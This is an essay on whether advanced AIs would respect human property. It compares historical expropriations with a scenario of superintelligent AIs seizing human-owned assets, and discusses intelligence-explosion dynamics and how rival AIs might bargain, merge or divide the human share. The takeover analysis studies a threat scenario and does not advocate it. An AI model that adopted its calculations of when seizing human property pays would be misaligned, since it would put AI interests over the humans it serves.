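Between 1609 and 1614, Philip III of Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to become Christians. Most went to North Africa. In the Kingdom of Valencia, they had been about a third of the population, and most were tenants on nobles' estates, often under harsh terms. According to History Today's *Spain’s Ethnic Cleansing of the Muslim Moriscos*, employers and landowners valued them as sober and hard-working, though many Christians doubted their conversion was sincere.

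In *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era* (2016), Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck found that total output fell in the districts that had lost their Moriscos, while output per person rose. If a district of 100 people producing 100 units lost a third of its people and a fifth of its output, the remaining 67 people would share 80 units, about 20% more each, because they could give up the worst land and farm the best. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that such gains disappear as people marry earlier and have more children. In Valencia this took so long that former Morisco districts still had higher output per person in 1786. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that institutions that let lords take a large share of the harvest may have discouraged growth, and that cultural differences may also have contributed.

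The new settlers don't seem to have become rich. Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche (2020), in *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne, 1610-1800*, used parish registers to compare five resettled villages with three neighboring villages that had never had Moriscos. People in the resettled villages married younger, and the population grew faster. But their wills show that they were poorer, and more of them moved away. If output per person was high and the farmers were still poor, the lords were probably taking much of the surplus.

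The lords suffered as well. The king let them keep the houses and goods that the Moriscos left behind, but this was poor compensation for losing the people who paid the rent. Many lords had also borrowed heavily, and the crown reduced the interest they owed, which shifted part of the loss to lenders who had played no part in the expulsion.

### German managers and German shareholders

When a country expels people and takes their property, it loses their work and may also be harmed by the seizure itself. Researchers can study these effects separately in Nazi Germany, because many firms lost Jewish managers without losing Jewish owners. In 1932 Jews were 0.8% of the population and held 15.8% of senior positions in the 655 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. (Huber and colleagues count anyone with a Jewish grandparent, as many Nazi officials did.) No law forced private firms to dismiss these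 managers before 1938, but a third had gone by the end of 1933 and almost all by 1938, in some cases because colleagues saw a chance to advance their own careers.

Huber and colleagues collected data on about 30,000 management positions and more than 240,000 share prices from 1929 to 1943. They compared firms that had many Jewish managers in 1932 with firms that had few or none. Using the 1932 share, rather than the date of each dismissal, avoids mistaking a firm's existing trouble for a result of the dismissals, since firms in trouble tend to dismiss managers.

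The average firm with Jewish managers lost 22% of its senior staff. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to firms that had employed none, and had not recovered ten years later. Dividends fell by about 7.5% and the yearly return on assets by 4.1 percentage points. The damage fell mainly on firms that lost a large share of their university-educated managers or of their links to other companies. Firms that lost few of either did about as well as those that had never employed Jews. Where Jews had been more than four-fifths of the university-educated managers, the share price fell by nearly half. Huber and colleagues put the total loss at about a billion marks, or 1.8% of Germany's national product in 1933.

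Seizing shares had no comparable effect. Apart from the effect of losing managers, firms with large Jewish shareholders did no worse than others. Most of these shareholders could not sell, and their holdings usually passed to new owners in whole blocks. Firms that the public regarded as Jewish, such as the Tietz department stores, lost value after 1935, when the government began to target them. Their share prices were lowest in 1939 and had fully recovered by 1943, by which time non-Jews had taken over all the firms.

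Because this method compares some firms with others, it can't detect any fear that the seizures caused equally among all investors in Germany. Berlin share prices rose for most of the 1930s, which is some evidence that other owners did not expect to be next. The evidence is weak because the government made it hard to move money abroad and investors had few alternatives.

The losses from the dismissals fell on the remaining shareholders. The state itself profited from robbing Jews, and after the pogrom of November 1938 it imposed a levy of a billion marks on German Jews, about as much as those shareholders had lost. These sums don't measure what the victims suffered. About 304,000 of Germany's 522,000 Jews emigrated before the war, and the Nazis murdered most of the rest.

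### When growth followed

Some expropriations did the economy no visible harm. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their land, perhaps a quarter of the farmland in England. Many of the monks and nuns received pensions. Henry soon sold much of the land to pay for his wars, so the Crown did not receive much of its later income.

*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (2021), by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, compares parishes where monasteries had owned land with parishes where they had not. The former monastic parishes later had more gentry, more innovation in farming and higher yields. A larger share of their people worked outside agriculture, and they eventually became more industrial. Heldring and colleagues attribute this to the way monks had held their land. The monks could not sell it, but it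 was fairly free of the feudal tenures that hampered commercial farming elsewhere, so once it came onto the market, buyers could put it to better use than most other land. The gain therefore came from removing a restriction on sale, and Henry VIII might have achieved much of it by letting the monks sell.

The monks had little warning of how far Henry VIII would go. The first act, in 1536, closed only houses with an income below £200 a year, and it praised religious life in the great monasteries. Many of the great monasteries' abbots sat in the House of Lords and did not stop it. Within four years Henry had closed their houses too. In 1547 his son's government took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead.

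The takings did not extend beyond the Church, partly because so many laymen now owned its land. When Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism in 1554, the pope's envoy had to agree that buyers could keep what they had bought. As in Weingast's model, Henry had shared the proceeds with people who could have resisted him. These people then defended the new titles.

Land reform in East Asia after the Second World War was closer to a seizure from rentiers. Japan, under American occupation, bought about a third of its farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants, at prices that inflation soon made almost negligible. South Korea limited each owner to three hectares and bought the rest with bonds, which lost most of their value during the Korean War. Taiwan set a similar limit in 1953 and paid landlords 70% of the price in bonds redeemable in rice and sweet potatoes, and 30% in shares of state-owned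 companies.

All three economies then grew very fast for decades. Economists disagree about how much the reforms contributed, but the reforms clearly did not scare off investment in general. The tenants stayed on the same fields and now kept the whole crop, so they had more reason to work. Owners of factories and shops could see that the laws covered only farmland above a stated limit. Taiwan's government even paid the landowners it expropriated partly in industrial property, which suggested that it did not plan to seize industry next.

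The people who made these decisions did not depend on the landlords either. American officials had no land in Japan, and Taiwan's rulers had only recently arrived from the mainland. A superintelligence that owed nothing to human owners could be just as free to choose where to stop expropriating.

### Owners who only own

| Who lost property | Did they or their workers leave or stop working? | What happened to output |
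|---|---|---|
| Russian peasants, 1918–21 | They sowed less | Collapsed |
| Ugandan Asians | They left | Manufacturing collapsed |
| Zimbabwe's white farmers | They and many of their workers left | Collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Moriscos | They left | Fell in total, rose per person |
| Jewish shareholders in Germany | The firms kept running | No measurable effect on share prices |
| English monasteries | Tenants kept farming | Later higher than elsewhere |
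| East Asian landlords | Tenants kept farming | Rose |

Most of the measurable damage came from losing people who worked, or from giving them a reason to stop. Humans who lived entirely on income from property would be like the German shareholders and the Japanese landlords. If AIs took their shares and land, the same AIs could keep running the same factories. These cases offer little support for the idea that taking property from people who live off it in itself harms the expropriator.

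The support that remains comes from Russia, because the Bolsheviks' seizures soon spread from rentiers to people who worked. The 1918 constitution took the vote away from people who lived on rent, interest or dividends, and declared that anyone who did not work should not eat. Assadi quoted the same slogan when discussing obsolete AIs with Filan. The government at first accused only richer peasants of hoarding grain, then made whole villages responsible for delivering it. By November 1920 public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers, so an artisan who had welcomed the seizure of landlords' estates in 1917 could have lost his own workshop three years later.

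Whether a seizure is profitable depends heavily on whether it spreads in this way, as a rough calculation shows. All property in rich countries today is worth about five years of national income. Suppose AIs seized human property and the alarm cost them 2.4 years of output, as much as Russia lost between 1918 and 1922. They would lose more than they gained unless humans had owned almost half of all property. If the alarm cost them 1.8% of one year's output, the size of the German loss, they would gain as long as humans had owned more than about 0.4%.

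These figures differ because producers expected different things to happen next. Russian peasants had good reason to think the government would take the next harvest too, and they could respond by not sowing it. Taiwanese factory owners had good reason to think their government would take only farmland. If AIs limited a seizure by law to human owners, the AIs that do the work would have similar reason to think their own property was safe, so the result would look much more like Taiwan's.

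## Whether established rights survive the loss of power behind them

Taiwan's landlords lost much of their land within about four years of the arrival of a government that owed them nothing, but other owners have kept estates for generations after losing every means of defending them. One explanation for why such rights last is path dependence, the tendency of an institution to persist because people have arranged their affairs around it and changing it would be difficult. If path dependence is strong enough, humans could keep their property among AIs for a long time because they had it first, even if AIs gained nothing from humans and no AI feared that its own property would be taken next.

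### Why institutions are hard to change

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. Nobody can predict the final mix at the start. But once the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw changes the share of red by less than a percentage point.

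The economist Brian Arthur gave four reasons why a technology can win and keep its place in this way, and Pierson follows another economist, Douglass North, in applying them to institutions. A land register illustrates all four. Setting one up takes years of surveys and lawsuits, but running it for another year is cheap. Lawyers and lenders learn its routines. Each user benefits when others use it too, since a bank lends against a house partly because it could sell the house to someone who trusts the same register. And because people expect the register to last, they sign thirty-year mortgages, which gives them a reason to keep it going.

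Pierson thinks politics is even harder to change than markets. Customers can leave a firm with a bad product for a rival, but citizens can't easily switch constitutions. Reforms hurt politicians now, while the benefits may arrive under their successors. People who write constitutions also deliberately make them hard to amend, sometimes to bind their opponents and sometimes to bind themselves so that others will trust them.

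Pierson also describes a process that works against the weak, in which people in authority rewrite the rules in their own favor, so that a small advantage in power grows into a large one. And a government can sometimes switch everyone to a new system at once, as Britain's did with the metric system. He thinks this is rare where switching is difficult, but the main obstacle in Britain was getting everyone to change together, which AIs with superhuman coordination would find easy. They would also lose little by giving up learned routines if they could replace a property register's software in an afternoon.

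A seizure that leaves the land register in place disrupts even less. Suppose a country has ten million land titles, and humans hold half a million of them. Abolishing registered ownership would hurt every owner and their lenders. Transferring only the human-held titles would hurt just those owners and anyone who relies on their titles, such as a bank that lent against one. So path dependence should protect a system of property better than it protects any particular owner in it. It should protect an owner best when other people depend on what she owns, and worst when all she has is a yearly payment from the treasury, because few others depend on that.

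### England after 1688

In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying more than £1 million he owed London bankers. His father and grandfather had forced rich subjects to lend to them and had dismissed judges who opposed them. North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable. Parliament had replaced one king with another and could do so again. It took control of taxes and borrowing, and an act of 1701 stopped kings from dismissing judges at will. The Crown accepted these limits and gained by doing so.

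North and Weingast's main evidence is what lenders did. The English government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million nine years later. It paid 14% interest on a large loan in 1693 and about 3% by the 1730s. With £140,000 a year to spend on interest, a government can borrow £1 million at 14% or almost £4.7 million at 3%.

Other scholars have questioned most parts of this account. Gregory Clark studied the returns on English land and rent charges from 1540 onward and found no change around 1688, which suggests that private owners already felt fairly safe. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and moved mostly with wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders' confidence depended on which party ran Parliament and was higher under the Whigs, who had close ties to the government's creditors. Julian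 Hoppit pointed out that a Parliament nobody could overrule was free to take property itself. It did so repeatedly, and whether it compensated the owners depended partly on their influence.

Ireland is the clearest example of that last point. Catholics owned about 22% of Irish land in 1688. Most had backed the deposed king, James II, and after his defeat the new regime confiscated many of their estates. By 1703 they owned about 14%. Laws restricting how Catholics could buy and inherit land then reduced their share to about 5% by the 1770s. Over the same period, London lenders grew steadily more confident that the government would keep its promises.

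Even if North and Weingast are right about 1688, the settlement shows only how rulers came to keep promises to people who could punish them. Landowners sat in Parliament, and the government needed its creditors to fund the next war. The settlement is a good argument for making commitments early, while both sides have power, but it can't show whether a commitment lasts after one side loses its power.

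### Princes without armies

Deposed rulers are a closer test because they lost power suddenly and often kept great wealth. Few people needed their labor, many hated them, and they were few enough that a law could easily name them all.

In November 1918, revolutions removed every monarch in Germany. The new republic left each state to settle with its own former ruling family. Several families went to court, where judges who had begun their careers under the monarchy often sided with them. The Communists and Social Democrats then proposed a national law that would take all the princes' property without compensation and use it for the unemployed, the war wounded and other people in need. In March 1926, about 12.5 million people signed a petition for it. In the referendum on June 20, about 14.5 million people voted yes and fewer than 600,000 voted no.

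The proposal failed anyway, despite winning 96% of the valid votes. President Paul von Hindenburg held that such a law would change the constitution and therefore needed the support of half of all eligible voters, about 20 million people, rather than half of those who voted. Opponents told their supporters to stay at home, and turnout was 39%. The rule favored existing arrangements, a bias Pierson describes, and it mattered that Hindenburg, who interpreted it, had been the Kaiser's field marshal.

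Landowners, business groups and churches also defended the princes with the argument that Assadi makes about Alaska, warning that a state that robbed princes would soon rob everyone. Some voters must have believed this, but about four million more people voted yes than had voted for the two parties behind the proposal at the previous election. Those extra voters evidently thought that princes were a special case.

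Under a settlement in October 1926, the Hohenzollerns, the former Prussian royal family, gave up most of their palaces and about 63,000 hectares of land, but kept about 96,000 hectares and received 15 million marks. The family kept these rights through the rest of the republic and the whole Nazi period. In 1945 the Soviet occupiers in eastern Germany took every estate larger than 100 hectares without compensation. They had no stake in German law and no reason to care what German landowners thought. After reunification the family sought compensation, but the law excluded anyone who had substantially helped the Nazis, and in 2023 the head of the family dropped his lawsuits.

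Austria took a different course after the same defeat. In April 1919, five months after Emperor Karl gave up power, its parliament seized the property of the court and the funds that held the Habsburg dynasty's common wealth. Family members could keep only what they could prove was personally theirs. A conservative government returned part of the wealth in 1935, the Nazis took it again, and after the war the republic restored the law of 1919. The 1955 treaty that ended the Allied occupation obliges Austria to keep that law in force. By then the state had run former Habsburg palaces and collections as public museums for decades, so path dependence now worked against the old owners.

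### A promise in the constitution

India's princes had a much stronger legal promise. Between 1947 and 1949 more than five hundred of them gave up their states, which covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. In return, the new government promised them yearly tax-free payments called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated with the princes, told the constituent assembly that they had given up their power to rule in exchange for this money, and that India was bound in honor to pay.

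By 1970 the princes' purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, or around 0.09 rupees per Indian, so hardly anyone could have noticed the saving from abolishing them. But several princes had gone into politics against the ruling Congress party, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was campaigning against privilege and poverty. In September 1970 her amendment to abolish the purses passed the lower house. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favor, a third of a vote short of the two-thirds needed. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes, but in December the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do that. Gandhi called an early election, won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and passed a new amendment abolishing the purses at the end of 1971.

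The guarantee therefore lasted about 22 years. It slowed the government down, since Gandhi needed a second attempt, a court case and an election to abolish it. But a constitutional guarantee only means that the strong need a larger majority to break their promise. Once the government had that majority, the princes had nothing left to trade for their payments, because they had handed over their states two decades before.

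The princes kept most of their palaces and personal property, although they lost some to taxes and land laws. Some had already turned palaces into hotels, whose staff, guests and lenders had an interest in the business. The purses, by contrast, supported only the princes' households, and few other Indians had reason to fear losing their own incomes next.

### A court above the state

The former king of Greece, Constantine II, could take his property claim to a court outside the country. He went into exile in 1967, the military government abolished the monarchy in 1973, and in 1974 about 69% of Greek voters chose to remain a republic. The royal family claimed three estates as private property, including thousands of hectares at Tatoi, north of Athens. The military government had confiscated them, but democratic governments treated their ownership as unsettled, and in 1992 one made a deal recognizing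 part of the claim. Two years later a new government canceled the deal and took all three estates by law without paying anything.

The family went to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2000 the court held that Greece could take the estates but had to pay some compensation. In 2002 it awarded the family €13.2 million, which Greece paid. The family had asked for several hundred million, but the court reasoned that the state need not always pay the full market price, and it took account of the family's past privileges.

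The court could not have sent anyone to collect the money, but Greece paid because it wanted good standing among other European states, which is a form of L. A former king with no army and no country received only a few percent of what he wanted, and he did not get the land back. For similar protection, humans would need a body that cared about their claims and that AIs wanted to keep on good terms with.

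### What French nobles kept

The French Revolution is the usual example of a ruling class that lost everything, but many nobles came out of it with their land. They owned perhaps a quarter of France in 1789. The revolutionary governments seized and sold the estates of nobles who fled abroad, but most nobles never left, and relatives or agents bought back some of what the state sold. By common estimates, nobles still held about a fifth of the land afterward, which means that they kept roughly four-fifths of what they had owned. (The figures are rough and vary a great deal by region.)

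Income that depended on other people's payments did much worse. Before the Revolution, peasants owed many nobles yearly dues on land they otherwise treated as their own. In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished some of these dues outright and told peasants to buy out the rest. Many stopped paying instead, and in July 1793 the Convention abolished what remained without compensation. Lenders to the state fared little better. In 1797 the government wrote off two-thirds of its debt, paying creditors for that part in vouchers that soon lost most of their value.

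When the French monarchy returned in 1814, Louis XVIII promised that the buyers of seized land could keep it, because too many people had bought, farmed and resold it for him to do otherwise. England's Queen Mary had accepted the sale of monastic land for the same reason. In 1825 Louis's brother, Charles X, compensated the former French owners with government bonds that had a face value of nearly a billion francs.

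| Owners and what they held | Lost power | How long they kept it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French nobles: dues | 1789 | Four years at most | Peasants refused to pay, then a law |
| French nobles: land | 1789 | Most of it, for generations | Confiscation, mainly for those who fled |
| Habsburgs: family funds | 1918 | Five months | A law |
| German princes: land | 1918 | 27 years in the east, and some families in the west still own theirs | Soviet occupation |
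| Indian princes: yearly payments | 1947–49 | About 22 years | A constitutional amendment |
| Indian princes: palaces | 1947–49 | Many families still own theirs | Tax and land laws took part |
| Greek royal family: estates | 1973 | 21 years, in dispute | A law, with partial compensation later |

Two of these seven holdings largely survived, three lasted between 21 and 27 years, and two were gone within five. These are famous cases, not a random sample. Outcomes varied in other cases too. Italy's constitution of 1948 took the property that its former kings held in the country, while the French Orléans family lost its estates to Louis-Napoleon in 1852 and recovered what remained of them twenty years later. Still, established rights delayed expropriation, often by decades. Land and buildings lasted better than payments, and a new majority or a foreign army that did not depend on the old arrangement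 usually ended the right.

Twenty years is a long time for a deposed prince, but a young person would not reach old age in that time. Humans might also get less than twenty years. The German and Indian delays came from elections, courts and legislative sessions, which move only as fast as people argue and vote. AIs that thought much faster might get through the same steps in weeks. Deposed rulers also had friends and relatives among the people who replaced them, and had once belonged to the same social class as many of the judges.

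Voters might also change their minds about owners in general. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that people put up with great fortunes partly because capitalism drives growth. Once AIs did all the work, voters might be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and he thinks it quite likely that governments would tax such fortunes down. The German vote of 1926 supports him, because the princes were already rich people with no job to do, and so does the Indian vote. In both cases, though, the voters were human, and the owners Alexander has in mind would be a small minority of humans.

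### Russia's money in Brussels

Europe is now deciding whether to take a much larger fortune from Russia. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and its allies froze the reserves that Russia's central bank kept abroad. Russia still owns the money but can't use or move it. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds and transfers securities for banks and investors. According to Belga News Agency's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026), Euroclear's frozen Russian holdings reached €200 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

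Most of the €1.13 billion that Euroclear earned on the money in that quarter went to the EU as a contribution on excess profits. In October 2024 the G7 countries approved a €45 billion loan to Ukraine, to be repaid from such profits. The freeze itself also reduces the value of Russia's claim. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a claim that Russia can't collect for ten years is worth about 60% as much as one it can collect today, and one it can't collect for twenty years about 36%, ignoring the small part of the income that Euroclear adds to the account. A stronger party can therefore take much of an owner's wealth while leaving the owner with legal title.

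In late 2025 the European Commission proposed going further with a "reparations loan". The legal scholar Dimitri Spieker explains the plan in the Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets*. The EU would borrow an amount equal to the frozen assets from Euroclear and similar institutions, which would hold EU debt in place of the cash, and lend the money to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim but could not enforce it while the freeze continued. The Commission chose this structure because seizing the money outright would probably conflict with state immunity, the rule of international law that protects a state's property from other states' courts and officials.

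Belgium objected that the careful design would not convince anyone. "Others will see things differently, and act accordingly," Prime Minister Bart De Wever warned. He feared that investors would regard the loan as an expropriation, and the European Central Bank shared his concern for investors and for the stability of the euro area, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again*. He also feared that Russia would sue and win damages. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put its core capital at about €9.2 billion, so the Russian holdings are more than twenty times the losses it could absorb. Belgian taxpayers might then have to pay the damages that Euroclear could not.

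A small loss of confidence could cost more than the assets are worth. EU governments owe roughly €15 trillion in total. If lenders permanently demanded an extra 0.07 percentage points of interest on that debt, governments would eventually pay about €10 billion more a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, those payments are worth about €200 billion today, as much as the whole Russian holding. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi officials had privately hinted they might sell European bonds if the G7 confiscated the money.

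On December 18, 2025, EU leaders decided not to use the Russian assets for the time being. Instead, they agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets, with the EU budget as security, and lend it to Ukraine without interest. At 3%, the interest would cost them about €2.7 billion a year. The other governments could have outvoted Belgium, which would have borne most of the risk of using the assets, and Spieker attributes their restraint partly to solidarity with it. They also reserved the right to use the assets to repay the loan later. In his view, they only postponed the question.

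Euromaidan Press' *Belgium and Germany hold the key to €210 billion in Russian assets* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called the question of using Russia's frozen assets "definitively resolved". But in August Sweden, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain asked the EU to look again at how it could use them, partly to spare their own taxpayers. Two weeks later, Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026) reported that Brussels said the assets were not the focus now. By mid-November the EU had still not taken the money, almost five years after freezing it.

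Russia has sued repeatedly in Belgian courts to release the assets, and by September 2026 it had lost every time. Its central bank now alleges that EU officials met Euroclear's staff over the summer and rewrote a regulation to fix legal problems that the bank's lawyers had pointed out. According to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026), the bank asked a Brussels court in November to send a bailiff to Euroclear for the evidence. If the allegation is true, one side of a dispute was able to change the rules while the case was running, which is Pierson's point about authority.

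Nobody knows how much harm a seizure would do, because nobody has tried it. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reports that Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told Le Soir that investors had already begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, and that no amount of capital would let the company survive a confiscation. She has an obvious interest in saying so. In the first half of 2026, after four years of the freeze, Euroclear's adjusted profit was 12% higher than a year earlier, so any doubts had not yet driven its customers away.

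The episode is the best current evidence that L can be large enough to restrain a stronger party. Governments under financial strain borrowed money and did not seize the €200 billion, largely because they feared how onlookers would react. But those onlookers were other governments with reserves in euros, and any of them might one day fall out with Europe and end up in Russia's position. AIs watching a seizure from humans could be much surer that they would never be human, so they might have less reason to fear the same treatment.

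Unlike humans facing a superintelligence, Russia can also retaliate. It has seized the assets of European companies that still operate there, and drones that officials suspected were Russian repeatedly disrupted Belgian airspace during the autumn of the negotiations. De Wever said he could accept the loan if other countries shared the legal and financial risks and those that also held Russian assets made similar commitments. He mainly objected to Belgium facing the consequences alone.

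## Whether several AIs would hold one another to rules that protect humans

European governments left Russia's money alone largely because other governments were watching. Assadi, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that a single superintelligence that could take everything by itself would have no peers watching it. Legal protection for humans therefore depends on there being several AIs of comparable strength that cannot agree to leave humans out.

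Counting AIs is harder than counting people because one program can run as a million copies. Yudkowsky and Soares count copies as one AI if they all work toward the same end and don't seriously compete with one another. By that definition, a world with a billion running copies might contain only one party.

### How one AI could leave the rest behind

The usual argument for a single winner starts from AIs that improve their own software. Better software lets the same chips do more work, including more AI research, which produces still better software. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth built a model of this loop around r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

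Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. But the AIs find the easy ideas first, so each doubling also takes more work than the one before. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many AIs do it, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much work and 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

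| r | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Almost 5 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 2 years and 1 month |
| 1.9 | 6 days | 14 months |

The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose one company starts two months ahead of another and neither can copy the other's work. If r is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If r is 1.9, the gap starts out about the same but grows to more than 25-fold by the leader's tenth doubling. If r is below 1, the follower slowly catches up.

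Estimates of r are poor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who warn in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that work on the question has used flawed data and models. Assadi points out that some estimates measure research effort by things like the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record every accepted change, and these data give the lowest estimate. For comparison, r is usually below 1 for soybean yields and between 2.5 and 5 for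 semiconductors. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r for AI is above 1.

A high r may not be enough for an intelligence explosion if research also needs chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it replaces them easily, an explosion is possible. If it doesn't, adding AI researchers without adding chips helps little, and an explosion can happen only if new ideas lead to further ideas so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a second limit, the tasks that only humans can do. If people still had to do a twentieth of the work, more and faster AIs could speed up research at most twentyfold until they learned to do that part too.

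Assadi adds that AIs cut off from new data would have to produce their own. They can discover facts about chess this way, but not facts about geography. This is how he gets from even odds on r to the 5–10% chance he gives a software explosion.

He last revised that estimate in January 2026, and more recent evidence points to a higher one. In the autumn, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will do better with AI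 researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These forecasts don't directly contradict Assadi, because AI labor can speed up research even if r is below 1; r determines whether each speed-up causes the next. But they weaken his reason for not worrying much, which was that AIs would have a long time to build up savings inside the human system. If AIs go from useful assistants to better than top experts within a year or two, they will have little time to save, so his 5–10% now looks too low.

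### How close the leaders are

An explosion would produce a single dominant AI only if one developer had it much earlier than the others. Today's leaders are close together. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. In November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65, OpenAI's 62 and Google's 61 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026; *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026; *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI's score had risen five points from one flagship model to the next, more than the four-point gap between first and third.

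The order also changes quickly. On October 27 Anthropic led with 58 and Google's best model had 50. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Google was first a day later with 59. Within three weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed it. The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put OpenAI's model first on tasks chosen for their economic value, such as chip design and trading.

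These scores cover only models that outsiders can use. As Chan and colleagues note, companies use their newest systems internally first, and a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. The public gap would then be a poor guide to the real one. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI that outperforms human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would keep the number of strong AIs higher, although two copies of a stolen model might not compete the way two different models would.

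If the race stayed this close, there might be three or four comparable AIs, each running as millions of copies. In a group that small, each would have good reason to fear the others. Any two of three equal AIs could rob the third, so a rule that lets the majority take from the minority would be dangerous for all of them. But three parties can also negotiate in a way that a million cannot. Whether humans are safer with three AIs than with a thousand depends on whether the three can make an agreement they all trust.

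### Dividing up the human share

AIs that decided to take human property would first have to decide who got what. At present, registers of land and shares settle who owns what. If AIs ignored the human entries, that property would have no settled owner, and the AIs could fight over it.

Hidden information, one of the two obstacles to agreement that Assadi stresses, could lead AIs to fight over human property. Suppose AIs A and B are dividing human property worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. A is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, so a fight is worth 56 to a strong A and 32 to a weak one. B doesn't know which it faces and thinks the two equally likely. If B offers 56, A accepts either way and B keeps 44. If B offers 32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 68, while a strong A fights and B expects 24. The lower offer is worth 46 to B on average, so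 B makes it, and there is a 50% chance of a fight.

If B could inspect A's mind, it would know what to offer, and there would be no war. This is why mutual inspection matters so much to Yudkowsky and Soares. But an AI that let a rival inspect it to prove its strength might also show the rival where to attack. A strong AI might therefore refuse, and B would again not know what to offer.

Commitment is a separate problem. Suppose A and B know everything about each other and agree to split the human-owned power stations equally. If A can build data centers next to its half in one year and B needs three years, B can foresee that A will soon be strong enough to demand the rest. A may sincerely promise not to, but in two years it will gain by breaking the promise, and B won't be able to stop it.

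The jointly built enforcer that Assadi calls a treaty bot might solve this, if A and B handed it enough chips and weapons that neither could defeat it. But it might have a hidden back door, and the handover itself would be risky. If A handed over its weapons an hour before B did, B could attack during that hour. They could reduce the risk of such an attack by each handing over a little at a time.

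AIs could also merge, either by fusing their minds or by building the single successor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Suppose AI A has a 60% chance of winning a war against AI B, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources. By fighting, A can expect to get 48% of the original resources and B 32%. Both would do better with a successor that devoted 60% of the resources to A's goals and 40% to B's. Dividing resources by each side's chance of winning would leave humans who could not win a war with no share.

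If several AIs merged into one, nobody would be left whose alarm mattered. So a single all-powerful AI could come about even if r was well below 1 and the leaders stayed evenly matched. The two problems above would make a merger harder, since A and B would have to agree on their odds and then trust the successor, but they would have to overcome these problems only once.

Assadi expects that AIs would still have to judge each other partly by past behavior, so a record of robbing owners would count against an AI. That is a reasonable guess, but his argument requires AIs to coordinate so poorly that they can't agree to make human property the one exception to their property rules.

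### What present models do to outsiders

Some experiments suggest that language models already treat AIs and people differently. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that models prefer text written by models. They asked several models, including GPT-4, to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. GPT-4 picked the product with the machine-written description nearly nine times in ten, while human judges did so little more than a third of the time. For papers, GPT-4 picked the one with the machine-written description about 78% of the time, and human judges about 61%.

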